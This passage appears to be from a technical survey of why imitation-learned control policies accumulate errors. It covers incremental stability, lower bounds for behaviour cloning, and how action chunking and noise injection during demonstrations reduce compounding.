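Far from zero, the state roughly halves at each step. Near zero, the pull toward zero is very weak, so a state that starts at 1 takes about 100 steps to reach 0.1 and about 10,000 to reach 0.01. Small perturbations also have large effects. A constant action error of 0.001 moves the rest point to 0.1, and an error a thousand times smaller still moves it to 0.01.

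General incremental input-to-state stability covers this system, but it gives only a crude estimate of the total deviation over a run. Tu and colleagues therefore define incremental gain stability, which compares totals. Let Δ(t) be the difference between a trajectory with perturbations u(t) and one without. For every horizon H, the condition is

Σ min(‖Δ(t)‖, ‖Δ(t)‖^a) ≤ c₁ ‖Δ(0)‖^q + c₂ Σ max(‖u(t)‖, ‖u(t)‖^b)

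The sum on the left runs from 0 to H, and the one on the right runs from 0 to H − 1. The constants c₁, c₂ and q are positive, and a and b are at least 1. The larger the exponent a, the more weakly the system shrinks small deviations. Exponentially stable systems have a = 1, and the cubic system above has a = 3.

Suppose two policies start from the same state, and the differences between their actions add up to E, with E no larger than 1. Then the deviations between their trajectories add up to at most a constant times

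H^(1 − 1/a) E^(1/a)

For a = 1, the expression reduces to E, and the horizon H no longer appears explicitly. For a = 3 and an action error of 0.001 at every step, E is 0.001 H and the expression equals 0.1 H. A rest point displaced by 0.1 would produce the same value, so the estimate scales correctly with the horizon for this system.

### How to verify the conditions

The definitions concern all trajectories, which nobody can run. A Lyapunov function replaces them with a test of single steps. For incremental stability it is a function V(x, x′) of two states that lies between two K∞ functions of their distance. At each step it must satisfy

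V(next pair) ≤ V(current pair) − ω(‖x − x′‖) + σ(‖u − u′‖)

where ω is of class K∞ and σ of class K. V then decreases whenever the states are far apart relative to the difference between the inputs. For the scalar closed loop with k = 0.6, V = |x − x′| works, since V(next pair) ≤ V − 0.5 |x − x′| + |u − u′|.

| Condition | Follows from | Single-step test |
|---|---|---|
| Input-to-state stability | Incremental input-to-state stability, if zero is a rest point | A function V(x) decreases when the state is large relative to the input |
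| Incremental input-to-state stability | Incremental gain stability, for comparisons with an unperturbed trajectory | A function V(x, x′) decreases when the states are far apart relative to the difference between the inputs |
| Incremental gain stability | Exponential incremental stability | The same test, with fixed powers of the distance and the input |
| Exponential incremental stability | Contraction, if the next state is Lipschitz in the action | The matrix inequality for M(x) |

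Tran and colleagues prove that a system without inputs is incrementally stable exactly when a function V of this kind exists. Failing to find such a function does not show that the system is unstable, because one may still exist.

The search is easiest for contraction. For a fixed ρ, the matrix inequality is linear in the entries of M, so standard convex optimisation can solve it. The tutorial *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) presents this as the main link between nonlinear systems and the well-understood linear ones. However, the inequality must hold at every state, which makes the problem harder. *Convex Equilibrium-Free Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2024) develops convex tests that cover a chosen region of states. When the dynamics are unknown, a neural network can replace a hand-derived function,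 as in *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems* (2025), which assumes that the system never leaves the region under study. *ContractionPPO* (2026) trains a contraction metric together with the policy.

### Conditions that hold only locally

A robot rarely satisfies any of these conditions everywhere. Suppose the motor in the scalar example cannot push harder than 1, and the gain is 0.6. Deviations halve at each step as long as the state is within about 1.67 of zero. At distances between 1.67 and 10, the motor pushes at its limit and the state still returns to zero, but the gap between two trajectories on the same side grows by 10% per step until they re-enter the inner region. Beyond 10, the motor is too weak and the state never returns.

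A local condition therefore also requires checking that the predicted deviation fits inside the region where the prediction holds. For the inner region, a sensor error of 0.01 gives a predicted deviation of 0.012, which fits easily. An error of 5 gives a predicted deviation of 6, which is meaningless because the trajectory would have left the region.

A random disturbance can also push the system out of the region. The definition in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) allows for both problems. Its bound applies only while the actions of the two trajectories differ by at most a distance d, and even then it may fail with a small probability δ. Both trajectories experience the same random disturbances. With independent disturbances, even two identical robots taking identical actions would drift apart, so comparing them would reveal little about the policy.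 *Continuous-Time Stochastic Contraction Induced by Common White Noise* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison in continuous time.

### From sensor errors to deviations

The policy turns a sensor error e(t) into the input perturbation w(t) = π(x + e(t)) − π(x). If the policy has Lipschitz constant L and no sensor error exceeds e in size, then

‖w(t)‖ ≤ L e

The run with wrong readings is therefore a run of the exact closed loop with an input perturbation of at most L e at each step. If that closed loop is exponentially incrementally stable, comparing it with the trajectory x\*(t) that exact readings produce from the same start gives

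‖x(t) − x\*(t)‖ ≤ C L e (1 + ρ + … + ρ^(t−1)) < C L e / (1 − ρ)

With C = 2, L = 3, e = 0.01 and ρ = 0.9, the deviation stays below 0.6 at any horizon. The bound is 0.39 after 10 steps and is within 1% of its limit after 44. If the units are metres, a sensor error of 1 cm could move the robot by up to 60 cm, which would ruin most manipulation tasks even though the closed loop is stable. With faster recovery, at ρ = 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, the limit falls to 0.12.

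The formula gives the exact worst case for the stable gains in the scalar example. In general it is pessimistic, because it assumes every error pushes in the most harmful direction.

Tu and colleagues likewise treat imitation errors as input perturbations of the expert's closed loop. The relevant errors occur on the states the learned policy visits, and behaviour cloning does not measure them.

### Policies that switch

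The derivation needs the Lipschitz constant L, and a policy that switches between two actions has none. For example, the system x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + u(t) is exponentially incrementally stable with C = 1 and ρ = 0.5. Suppose its policy chooses +1 if the reading is zero or positive and −1 if it is negative. From an initial state of 0.001, the system converges to 2 if all readings are exact. If the first reading is 0.002 too low, the policy chooses −1 instead, and the system converges to −2 even if every later reading is exact.

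The step ‖w(t)‖ ≤ L e fails because the perturbation near the switching point is 2, no matter how small the sensor error is. The closed loop is also no longer incrementally stable, so it has no constants C and ρ for the formula. Two actions never differ by more than 2, so the stability of the dynamics alone still keeps the trajectories within 2 / (1 − 0.5) = 4 of each other, but this bound does not shrink as the sensor improves.

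Replacing the jump with a steep ramp does not help. A ramp from −1 to 1 over a width of 0.01 has a slope of 200, so L is finite, but near zero the closed loop multiplies each deviation by 200.5.

Randomizing the action can avoid this problem. Suppose the probability of choosing +1 rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the reading goes from −0.5 to 0.5. A sensor error of 0.01 then changes this probability by at most 0.01. One can pair runs with exact and wrong readings so that, from the same state, they draw the same action at least 99% of the time, and in those cases there is no input perturbation. Cao and Xie rely on this property, called total variation continuity, which Block and colleagues introduced. It limits how likely the action is to differ, whereas a Lipschitz constant limits how much it differs. A deterministic policy has this property only if its action never changes, because any change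 takes the old action's probability from 1 to 0.

### Stability and value functions

Reinforcement learning usually describes a policy by its returns, so its counterpart to the stability bound is the regularity of the Q-function, which gives the expected total reward or cost of taking an action in a given state and then following the policy. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this function is Lipschitz in the action if the policy has Lipschitz constant L, its closed loop is exponentially incrementally stable, and the cost of each step changes by at most as much as the state and action do.

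The proof follows one changed action through the run. A change of size r alters the immediate cost by at most r. After j further steps the state has moved by at most C ρ^(j−1) r, and the policy's reaction adds L times as much, so the cost of that step changes by at most (1 + L) C ρ^(j−1) r. Adding all the steps gives

r + (1 + L) C r / (1 − ρ) ≤ (2 + L) C r / (1 − ρ)

With C = 2, L = 3 and ρ = 0.9, the Lipschitz constant is 100. If the learned policy's action errors on the expert's states add up to 0.01 over a run, its cost exceeds the expert's by at most 1. This bound requires no discount and does not depend on the horizon. For the scalar example with k = 0.6, the constant is 5.2, although the condition based on Lipschitz constants alone would require a discount below 0.59. But the lemma assumes that the learned policy's closed loop is stable, which the expert's stability does not guarantee.

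The converse needs more than one reward. A reward for height, for example, doesn't measure sideways motion. Pfrommer and colleagues consider a family of rewards that distinguishes any two states, such as one reward for each coordinate. For deterministic systems with a Lipschitz policy, they prove that incremental stability is equivalent to a regularity condition on the value functions and Q-functions. The condition must hold for every reward in the family and every way of weighting the time steps. The functions must also become less sensitive to the initial state as the weight moves to later steps.

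The equivalence holds because an opponent may choose the reward and the weights. The opponent can put almost all the weight on step t, which makes the value nearly equal to the reward at that step, and then base the reward on the coordinate in which the two trajectories differ most. If the two values are still close, the trajectories must be close at step t.

Under a single fixed discount, the opponent must also be able to change the reward from step to step, because otherwise differences in reward can cancel over time. For example, in the system x(t+1) = −x(t) with reward x, the undiscounted total over an even number of steps is zero from every initial state, although the distance between trajectories never shrinks.

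Even with changing rewards, if the rewards are Lipschitz, a constant discount γ below one guarantees only a bound on the deviation between trajectories that may grow like γ^(−t). With γ = 0.99, this bound allows deviations to grow 2.7-fold in 100 steps and 56-fold in 400. In the scalar example, a gain of 0.095 multiplies the deviation by 1.005 at each step. The discounted value function is then Lipschitz for every Lipschitz reward, but the deviation between two trajectories grows tenfold about every 460 steps.

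## Why can a stable system and a stable expert still produce a diverging imitator?

If a learned policy's own closed loop is exponentially incrementally stable, its error when deployed cannot be much larger than its error on the expert's trajectories. But the demonstrations may not contain enough information for a learner to make that loop stable. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the system is stable both without control and under the expert. Errors then grow exponentially with the horizon for a large class of ordinary policies. The proof builds on two small linear systems.

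### Swapping the experts

The state has two coordinates, p and q, and the action has two components, u and v. The systems depend on a parameter. With a value of 0.4 they are

System 1: p(t+1) = 1.4 p(t) + 0.6 q(t) + u(t) and q(t+1) = −0.6 p(t) + 0.2 q(t) + v(t)

System 2: p(t+1) = −0.9 p(t) + 0.6 q(t) + u(t) and q(t+1) = 0.2 q(t) + v(t)

Each system has its own expert:

Expert 1: u = −1.4 p − 0.6 q and v = 0.6 p

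Expert 2: u = 0.9 p − 0.6 q and v = 0

Substituting the actions into the dynamics gives one matrix for each combination. The combination is stable if all eigenvalues are below one in size.

| Combination | Rows of the matrix | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| System 1, no action | (1.4, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.2) | 0.8 twice |
| System 2, no action | (−0.9, 0.6) and (0, 0.2) | −0.9 and 0.2 |
| System 1 with expert 1 | (0, 0) and (0, 0.2) | 0 and 0.2 |
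| System 2 with expert 2 | (0, 0) and (0, 0.2) | 0 and 0.2 |
| System 1 with expert 2 | (2.3, 0) and (−0.6, 0.2) | 2.3 and 0.2 |
| System 2 with expert 1 | (−2.3, 0) and (0.6, 0.2) | −2.3 and 0.2 |

For system 1 without action, the eigenvalues solve λ² − 1.6λ + 0.64 = 0, which is (λ − 0.8)² = 0. The other matrices are triangular, so their eigenvalues are the diagonal entries. Both systems are stable without action and with their own expert. Swapping the experts makes p grow 2.3-fold at every step, so an error of 0.001 exceeds 1 within nine steps.

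Without control, system 1 is stable only because its coordinates are linked. On its own, p would grow by 40% per step, but a positive p pushes q down, and a negative q then pulls p back. Expert 1 breaks this link by cancelling the influence of q on p, and instead removes p directly. Expert 2 also cancels the influence of q, but its correction to p has the opposite sign because p flips sign at every step in system 2.

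### What the demonstrations leave open

Suppose every demonstration starts with p = 0. Both experts then choose u = −0.6 q and v = 0, and in both systems p stays at zero while q shrinks to a fifth of its value at each step. The recordings are identical, so no amount of such data can reveal which system is real.

Near zero, a smooth policy that reproduces these actions must behave like u = a p − 0.6 q and v = b p. The data do not constrain a or b. At each step this policy multiplies p by 1.4 + a in system 1 and by −0.9 + a in system 2. System 1 is stable only if a is between −2.4 and −0.4, and system 2 only if a is between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value of a stabilizes both. Even with the best compromise, a = −0.25, |p| grows by 15% per step in both systems, or about a thousandfold in 50 steps.

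A policy that takes no action would be safe, since both systems are stable without control. But it leaves out the expert's −0.6 q, and more demonstrations do not reduce that error.

An imitator can copy almost perfectly and remain stable, but only with a very steep policy. With u = −0.05 p − 0.59 q and v = −30 p, the largest eigenvalue has magnitude about 0.93 in system 1 and 0.55 in system 2, and the policy differs from both experts by only 0.01 q on the demonstrated states. But any error in p pushes q about 30 times as far before both decay. A lower bound therefore has to depend on how steep the learned policy is allowed to be.

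The construction still needs a source of error, because a learner could copy these linear experts exactly and keep p at zero. Simchowitz and colleagues add a second region of states, where half of the runs start. There the expert follows an unknown curved function that takes the system exactly to zero in one step. A learner can only approximate this function from a finite number of demonstrations, so it misses zero slightly, in the direction of p. The instability then makes this error grow. The expert never misses, so its demonstrations contain no example of how to correct p.

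### The exponential bound

Theorem 1 extends the argument to smooth nonlinear systems. Let n be the number of demonstrations, k the number of variables in the unknown function and s ≥ 2 the number of derivatives that the function is known to have. Define ε_n = n^(−s/k). The theorem constructs a family of systems and experts that are all exponentially incrementally stable, both with and without the expert. In this family, a learner can reduce its expected on-expert error, summed over the run, to a constant times ε_n. But for every learning algorithm that returns policies of a certain simple kind, there is a member of the family on which the expected cost exceeds the expert's by at least

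C₂ min(1.05^H ε_n, 1/(M L²))

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the policy's average action, M limits its curvature, and C₂ depends only on k and s.

The factor 1.05^H is about 131 for a horizon of 100 and about 17,000 for 200. If s = k, then ε_n = 1/n, and offsetting 100 additional steps takes about 131 times as many demonstrations. If k is twice s, it takes about 17,000 times as many.

The second term in the minimum is a cap that falls as L and M rise, so the theorem permits a lower cost for steep policies like the one with a slope of −30. If M L² = 40 and ε_n = 0.001, the growing term reaches the cap after about 66 steps, and the lower bound stops growing. Theorem 2 shows that a cost of this order occurs with at least a fixed probability, so rare disasters do not explain the average cost.

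A simple policy chooses each action from the current state alone. Its average action is a smooth function of the state, with the limits L and M, and any randomness around that average has the same distribution in every state. Smooth deterministic neural networks qualify, as do policies that add Gaussian noise of a fixed size. The bound covers any method that learns such a policy without interacting with the system, including behaviour cloning, reinforcement learning from recorded data and methods that infer the expert's reward. Knowing the cost function or having longer demonstrations does not help.

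Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on their hard system. During behaviour cloning, the policy's error on held-out expert data fell, but it performed worse when run on the system. Random actions did worse than the learned policies at first but better in the long run, because their errors did not accumulate.

Giving the learner the dynamics would remove the difficulty. In the example, a learner given the dynamics of system 1 could choose any a between −2.4 and −0.4. In general, it could search only policies that stabilise the known system, although Simchowitz and colleagues warn that this search may require a lot of computation. The Lipschitz bound on the Q-function would then limit the extra cost to a constant times the on-expert error. Fitting a model to the same demonstrations would not identify the dynamics, because both systems fit the demonstrations equally well.

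### Random policies and unstable systems

The restriction to simple policies is essential. Consider the system x(t+1) = ±1.05 x(t) + u(t), where the sign is unknown to the learner. A policy with memory can infer the sign from one step and cancel the growth in the next. A memoryless policy can stabilize the system without knowing the sign if it need not be smooth. It applies the control for a plus sign in some bands of |x| and the control for a minus sign in others, with the bands spaced so that the wrong control soon pushes the state into a band with the right one.

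Randomness that depends on the state also helps. Suppose the policy chooses 1.05 x or −1.05 x with equal probability. At each step, the state either grows by a factor of 2.1 or drops to zero and stays there. After t steps, it is nonzero with probability 2^(−t). If the initial error is 0.001 and each error is capped at 1, the average error never exceeds about 0.0016. Simchowitz and colleagues call this a benevolent version of gambler's ruin, in which a gambler who keeps staking everything eventually loses it all.

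Theorem 3 therefore gives a weaker bound for a wider class of random policies. The average action must still be smooth, and the randomness must not come mainly from rare, very large actions. This covers Gaussian noise whose size depends on the state and mixtures of a few smooth policies. With enough demonstrations, the root-mean-square cost on some member of the family is at least a constant times

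min(1.05^H ε_n, ε_n^(1−c))

where c is between 0 and 1 and depends on how the policy spreads its randomness. The growth is still exponential at first, but it stops much earlier. If c were 0.1, making ε_n a thousand times smaller would lower the second term about 500-fold. Gambler's ruin shows that this construction cannot yield a fundamentally stronger result.

When the system is unstable without control, even these remedies can fail. In Theorem 4, the expert stabilises the system, but every learner faces an extra cost of at least C₂ min(2^H ε_n, 1) on some member of the family. The bound holds even for learners that use memory, abrupt switches or any kind of randomness. At each step, the system enlarges the state and applies an unknown rotation, which changes from step to step. In many dimensions, an action chosen without knowing the rotation is almost perpendicular to the error it should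 cancel. The theorem requires H to be at most ½ e^(d/8) for a state with d coordinates, so a horizon of 100 requires at least 43 coordinates.

### Why discrete actions are easier

Errors compound much less when actions are discrete. Ross and Bagnell's bound of H²ε mistakes is H times the total on-expert error, the measure in Theorem 1. The factors H and 1.05^H are similar at 100 steps, but at 200 steps they are 200 and about 17,000.

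Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, removed the remaining dependence on the horizon in some cases. They study behaviour cloning with the log-loss, which maximises the total log-probability that the policy assigns to the expert's actions. Let the learner choose among N policies that include the expert, let the expert be deterministic, and let the total reward of a run be between 0 and R. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy then falls short of the expert by at most

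8 R ln(2N/δ) / n

With a million policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.14 R for a run of any length. The bound can still depend on the horizon H indirectly, through R or ln N. R equals H if each step can earn a reward of 1, and ln N typically grows in proportion to H if the policy has separate parameters for each step. For experts that randomise, the error may fall only as fast as 1/√n.

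The proof compares the expert and the learner over whole runs. The expert acts, and at each state the learner names the action it would have taken. The shortfall is at most R times the probability that their actions ever differ. This probability is the same if the learner acts and the expert names the actions, because both runs are identical until the first disagreement. Training with the log-loss estimates the distribution of whole runs, so it controls this probability directly, without adding up errors step by step.

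With continuous actions, the learner and a deterministic expert usually differ at the first step, even if only slightly. The probability of a disagreement is then 1 and the bound is useless. Proposition 2.3 of Simchowitz and colleagues shows that better training cannot fix this. The learner observes a function on the interval from 0 to 1, with Lipschitz constant 1, at n random points without noise. It can reduce its typical error to about 1/n, but in the worst case its prediction at a new point has zero probability of being exactly right. The proof draws the function at random as a sum of more cosine waves than there are data points. Given the data, the value at a new point still has a continuous distribution, so any specific guess is almost surely wrong.

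Rounding the actions to a finite set makes exact agreement possible again, but the rounding error enters the dynamics as an input perturbation and can compound in turn. Cao and Xie bound the damage when the system is exponentially incrementally stable around the expert's trajectories even without feedback, and the rounded policies are total variation continuous. For an expert that is still random after rounding, the extra cost is at most of order

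H √(ln(N/δ)/n) + H² ε_q

where ε_q is the average rounding error. The method of rounding matters as well. Cao and Xie construct a stable system with a smooth expert and a rounding rule whose average error on the expert's states is only of order ε_q, yet the rounded expert loses an amount proportional to the horizon.

They also reply to the exponential bound. Under the same stability condition, if the learned policy is total variation continuous, the extra cost is at most of order H times the total on-expert error. But such a policy can't copy a deterministic expert closely. Suppose the probability of choosing a different action rises by at most κ per unit of distance between states, while the expert's action changes by L per unit. In two states 1/(2κ) apart, the learner can choose the same action at least half the time, although the expert's actions differ by L/(2κ). The learner's average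 error over the two states is therefore at least L/(8κ). Increasing κ lowers this minimum error but raises the cost bound in proportion, so the two effects cancel. The bound avoids exponential growth, but it includes an error that more demonstrations cannot remove.

### Can the expert repair a mistake?

Theoretical results on imitation with discrete actions often assume recoverability. The recoverability parameter μ is the largest drop in performance that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is small for a car that drifts within its lane and large for one that drives off a bridge. DAgger, a method by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, asks the expert to label states that the learner itself has reached. According to Foster and colleagues, its shortfall is at most of order μ H ln N / n, which is linear in the horizon H if mistakes are easy to repair and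 quadratic if one mistake can ruin the rest of the run. Their log-loss result does not require recoverability, because a policy that agrees exactly with the expert throughout a run has no mistakes to repair.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* describes incremental stability as the continuous counterpart of recoverability. In both linear systems above, recovery is easy because the expert removes any error in p in a single step. The imitator still diverges because recoverability concerns what the expert would do after a mistake, and the recordings don't show that. Asking the expert for one action at a state with p = 1 and q = 0 would supply the missing information, since the expert would choose u = −1.4 in system 1 and u = 0.9 in system 2.

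### How much this matters for ordinary tasks

The theorems are about the worst case. Theorem 1 shows only that no simple learner is safe on every member of the family, and a learner that chooses a = −1.4 in system 1 is stable. The theorem also assumes that the demonstrations never vary in the critical direction. Human demonstrations usually vary a little in every direction, and data that are spread out enough avoid the problem.

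Theorem 1 assumes that the system is stable without control. This assumption makes the result surprising, but it does not hold for most manipulation tasks, where a misplaced object stays misplaced until the robot moves it. Theorem 4 drops the assumption, but it relies on a system that rotates its state unpredictably in 43 dimensions, and few robots behave this way.

The growth rate also depends on what the robot's commands mean. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the error of a memoryless policy can grow like 2^H when the dynamics and the policy all have Lipschitz constant 1. The 2 is the factor L_x + L_u L_π, here 1 + 1 × 1. If the action is a target position that the robot reaches within one step, the next state is roughly the action itself, so L_x is close to zero and the factor is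 1. Errors then add up instead of multiplying, and the growth is only of order H². If the policy's Lipschitz constant is 1.05 instead of 1, however, the worst case is exponential again.

Experimental results are mixed. Foster and colleagues trained imitators on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker with continuous actions, and found that the imitators' shortfall, relative to the available reward, did not grow with the length of the run. Lazzati and colleagues trained diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, to choose one action at a time from the latest observation. These policies succeeded in 69% of runs across 90 simulated manipulation tasks in Libero. In another set of tasks, Robomimic, they succeeded in 84% of runs at moving a can but only 28% at hanging a tool and 3% at a transport task.

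Compounding is only part of the explanation for these failures. The human demonstrators often paused, for instance after gripping a drawer handle, and a memoryless policy has no record of how long it has waited. But on several Libero tasks, the memoryless policy predicted the demonstrators' actions about as well as policies that used older observations, yet it succeeded much less often than a policy that executed chunks of actions. Compounding would produce such a gap, but the result does not test Theorem 1, because a diffusion policy's randomness can vary with the state.

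Smooth deterministic policies are closer to what the theorem covers. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared them with generative policies, which sample their actions from a learned distribution, on 28 benchmarks using the same network architectures. The generative policies were more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that demand high precision. In one comparison using human demonstrations, they succeeded in 78% of runs, against 58% for the deterministic policies. When a deterministic policy supplied the demonstrations instead, the rates were 72% and 64%. The second result fits the prediction that a more complex policy can help even when the expert is simple, but the policies generally executed action chunks, so the comparison is weak evidence about memoryless ones.

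## Can different data or longer action chunks stop errors from compounding?

The exponential lower bounds of Simchowitz and colleagues hold for particular combinations of policy and data. Theorem 1 covers memoryless policies in systems that are stable without control, so it doesn't apply to a policy that executes whole chunks of actions. Theorem 4 covers every learner, but only if all the data come from the expert's undisturbed runs, so a general remedy for systems that are unstable without control has to change the data.

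### How a chunk lets errors fade

In the linear example, an imitator that follows expert 2 in system 1 reproduces every demonstration exactly, yet multiplies an error in p by 2.3 at each step. If the imitator instead chooses ℓ actions at once, it can compute them by simulating expert 2 in system 2. In that simulation, the expert brings p to zero in one step, so from p = 1 and q = 0 the chunk is u = 0.9 followed by zeros. When the chunk is applied in system 1, the first action raises p to 2.3. The remaining actions are zero and system 1 is stable without control, so the error peaks at about 3.1 and then shrinks. The next chunk starts from the remaining error.

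| Chunk length | Error in p after one chunk, relative to its start |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1.8 |
| 15 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.38 |
| 30 | 0.06 |

From 15 steps on, every chunk shrinks the error, although the imitator still has the wrong expert and the wrong system.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* proves a general version. The real dynamics must be exponentially incrementally stable without feedback, with constants C and ρ. The policy must have a Lipschitz constant L and stabilise some model of the dynamics with the same C and ρ, but this model need not resemble the real system.

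Suppose two runs are δ apart when a chunk begins. The dynamics reduce this initial difference to at most C ρ^ℓ δ by the end of the chunk. The two chunks also contain different actions. In the model the two simulated runs converge, so their actions at step i differ by at most L C ρ^i δ. The real dynamics then have ℓ − 1 − i steps left to shrink the effect of that difference, which multiplies it by at most C ρ^(ℓ−1−i). The powers of ρ combine to ρ^(ℓ−1) whatever i is, and there are ℓ actions, so the final difference is at most

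C ρ^ℓ δ + L C² ℓ ρ^(ℓ−1) δ ≤ (1 + L) C² ℓ ρ^(ℓ−1) δ

For long chunks the power of ρ outweighs the factor ℓ, and errors shrink from one chunk to the next. The paper summarises the required length as

ℓ > log(constants) / log(1/ρ)

where the constants are a polynomial in L and C. If they come to 10, the formula gives 22 steps for ρ = 0.9 and 4 steps for ρ = 0.5. These are rough figures, because the formula leaves out numerical factors and the ℓ in front of the power. With (1 + L) C² = 10, the full bound first falls below δ at 63 steps for ρ = 0.9 and at 8 steps for ρ = 0.5.

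Once the chunks are long enough, the trajectory error is at most a constant times the on-expert error, regardless of the horizon. Both errors are sums of squared differences, with each step of the trajectory error capped at 1. The theorem concerns the actions that the policy executes before it observes again. A policy that predicts 22 actions, executes the first and then observes again is memoryless, so Theorem 1 still applies to it.

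When the dynamics are unstable, waiting makes errors larger. Take the scalar system x(t+1) = 1.1 x(t) + u(t) with a gain of 0.6, and suppose the chunks come from a slightly wrong model with a factor of 1.05. With a new reading at every step, the mismatch does no harm, and deviations still halve. With chunks of length ℓ, the fraction of a deviation that remains after each chunk is

0.923 × 0.45^ℓ + 0.077 × 1.1^ℓ

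The second term is the part the planned actions do not cancel. For ℓ ≥ 27, the total exceeds 1 and the loop is unstable.

### Chunking in simulation

Simchowitz and colleagues tested several policies on a milder version of their hard system, training each on 8,192 expert runs. They measured how far each policy drifted over up to 32 steps in the direction the expert keeps at zero. Errors compounded strongly under plain behaviour cloning. A diffusion policy that chose one action at a time drifted less, and executing chunks of 4 or 8 actions reduced the drift further.

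Without control, disturbances in this system eventually fade by only about 6% per step, so with constants of 10 the formula gives a threshold of about 36 steps per chunk. The shorter chunks still helped, which suggests that chunks don't need to be nearly that long. But 32 steps may be too few to distinguish slow error growth from none. In the table above, chunks of 4 steps do not stabilise the loop, but they cut the error's growth from 130% per step to an average of 33%.

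The chunking paper used a similar system, with 100 expert runs of 64 steps, and trained policies with chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 actions. Errors still compounded exponentially for policies that observed often, and longer chunks mitigated this. Differences in fit are unlikely to explain the improvement, since every policy copied the recorded actions almost perfectly, with a training error of at most 10⁻⁶.

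A second experiment used the tool-hanging task from Robomimic. A deterministic policy with access to the full state supplied 50 or 100 successful demonstrations. The learners predicted between 4 and 32 actions at a time and executed some or all of them. Longer predictions helped a little. Executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate much more, but beyond a certain length the rate fell again. At 20 actions per second, a robot executing a chunk of 32 goes 1.6 seconds without feedback.

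The actions in this task were target positions, so contraction is plausible, at least for the arm. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has no low-level controller to track targets, and chunking performed very badly on it.

The theorem requires that learners be made to stabilise a model. These learners only had to predict several actions at once, so the theorem does not strictly cover them, and something in the networks or their training must have supplied enough stability.

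### Adding noise while the expert acts

Noise injection works on systems that are unstable without control. The robot executes the expert's action plus a small random disturbance, but the recorded action is the one the expert chose, without the disturbance. In the linear example, a disturbance pushes p away from zero, and the expert's response reveals the gain, which could not be determined from the noiseless recordings.

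An imitator's mistakes enter the system through its actions, so random disturbances to the expert's actions lead to the same kinds of states. These disturbances also spread the data most widely where errors last longest. If the system under the expert's control multiplies a deviation by ρ at each step, independent noise with standard deviation σ produces states with a standard deviation of up to σ / √(1 − ρ²), which is 1.15σ for ρ = 0.5 and 2.3σ for ρ = 0.9. Sparse data is acceptable in directions that the disturbances barely reach, because an imitator's errors barely reach them either.

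Recording the executed action instead would teach the learner to reproduce the noise. HalfCheetah has six motor commands between −1 and 1, and noise of total size 1 shifts each command by about 0.4. Policies trained on the noisy commands failed badly, while training on the commands from before the noise was added, taken from equally noisy runs, improved performance.

Some runs should have no noise. Suppose x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) in many dimensions, and the expert chooses u = −x. Without noise, the state reaches zero in one step and stays there. With noise of size σ, almost every later state is about σ away from zero, because a random vector with many coordinates is rarely much shorter than usual. A smooth policy can therefore match the expert on every noisy recording and still choose an action at zero that is off by an amount proportional to σ², an error that one run without noise would reveal.

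With half of the runs clean, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* bounds the trajectory error by a constant times

(H / σ²) × (error on the combined demonstrations)

The expert's closed loop must be exponentially incrementally stable, but the dynamics need not be stable on their own. The dynamics and both policies must be smooth, which excludes sudden contacts, and their curvature limits how large the noise level σ can be. Below that limit, more noise gives a better bound. If the data contains only noisy runs, the bound has an extra term that grows with σ, so the best noise level would shrink as the learner improved.

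If large mistakes are also rare enough, the horizon matters even less. The bound then becomes a constant times the error on clean runs, plus another constant times H/σ⁴ times the square of the error on the combined runs. With both constants equal to 1, H = 300, σ = 0.5 and both errors equal to 10⁻⁵, the second term adds about 5% to the first.

DAgger and DART instead gather data in several rounds. In DAgger, the expert labels states that the learner reaches. In DART, the expert stays in control, and noise shaped to match the current learner's errors disturbs the expert's actions. The paper compared both methods with one-off noise injection on HalfCheetah and on Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, in runs of 300 steps. DAgger and DART split the same number of demonstrations over five rounds.

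On HalfCheetah, where σ ranged from 0.01 to 1, simple noise matched DAgger and DART when it was large enough. On Humanoid, where σ ranged from 0.05 to 0.25, simple noise was reliable, while DAgger and DART sometimes did worse because DAgger's early learners produced poor runs and DART's noise was too aggressive. Simple noise also has a limit, because the recording ends when the figure falls over. The largest setting kept about 80% of the possible steps.

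So on these tasks, the expert did not need to see the learner's mistakes. But the experts were trained policies that respond instantly to any disturbance, which a person guiding a robot arm may not do. The paper also warns that uniform noise may be unsuitable for highly dexterous work.

Noise also helped on the tool-hanging task, but it works poorly with long chunks. A learner that predicts 32 actions from one observation has no information about disturbances that arrive during the chunk, so the expert's corrections to them look like random variation in the training data.

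### When the demonstrations already vary enough

Theorem 5 of Simchowitz and colleagues shows that plain behaviour cloning is safe if the expert's states are sufficiently spread out. At each step after the first, they must have a probability density whose logarithm changes by at most L per unit of distance inside some convex region. The probability that a state lies outside this region, or within a distance σ₀ of its edge, must be at most ε. The expert's loop must again be exponentially incrementally stable, and both policies must be smooth. If the on-expert error is below both σ₀ and 1/L, the extra cost is at most a constant times

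H × C² / (1 − ρ)² × (on-expert error + √ε)

The constant depends on the number of state coordinates and on the size and curvature of the policies. The bound grows only linearly with the horizon, even if the system is unstable without control. However, because the bound contains √ε, even a probability of one in 10,000 adds as much as an on-expert error of 0.01, and more demonstrations do not reduce this term.

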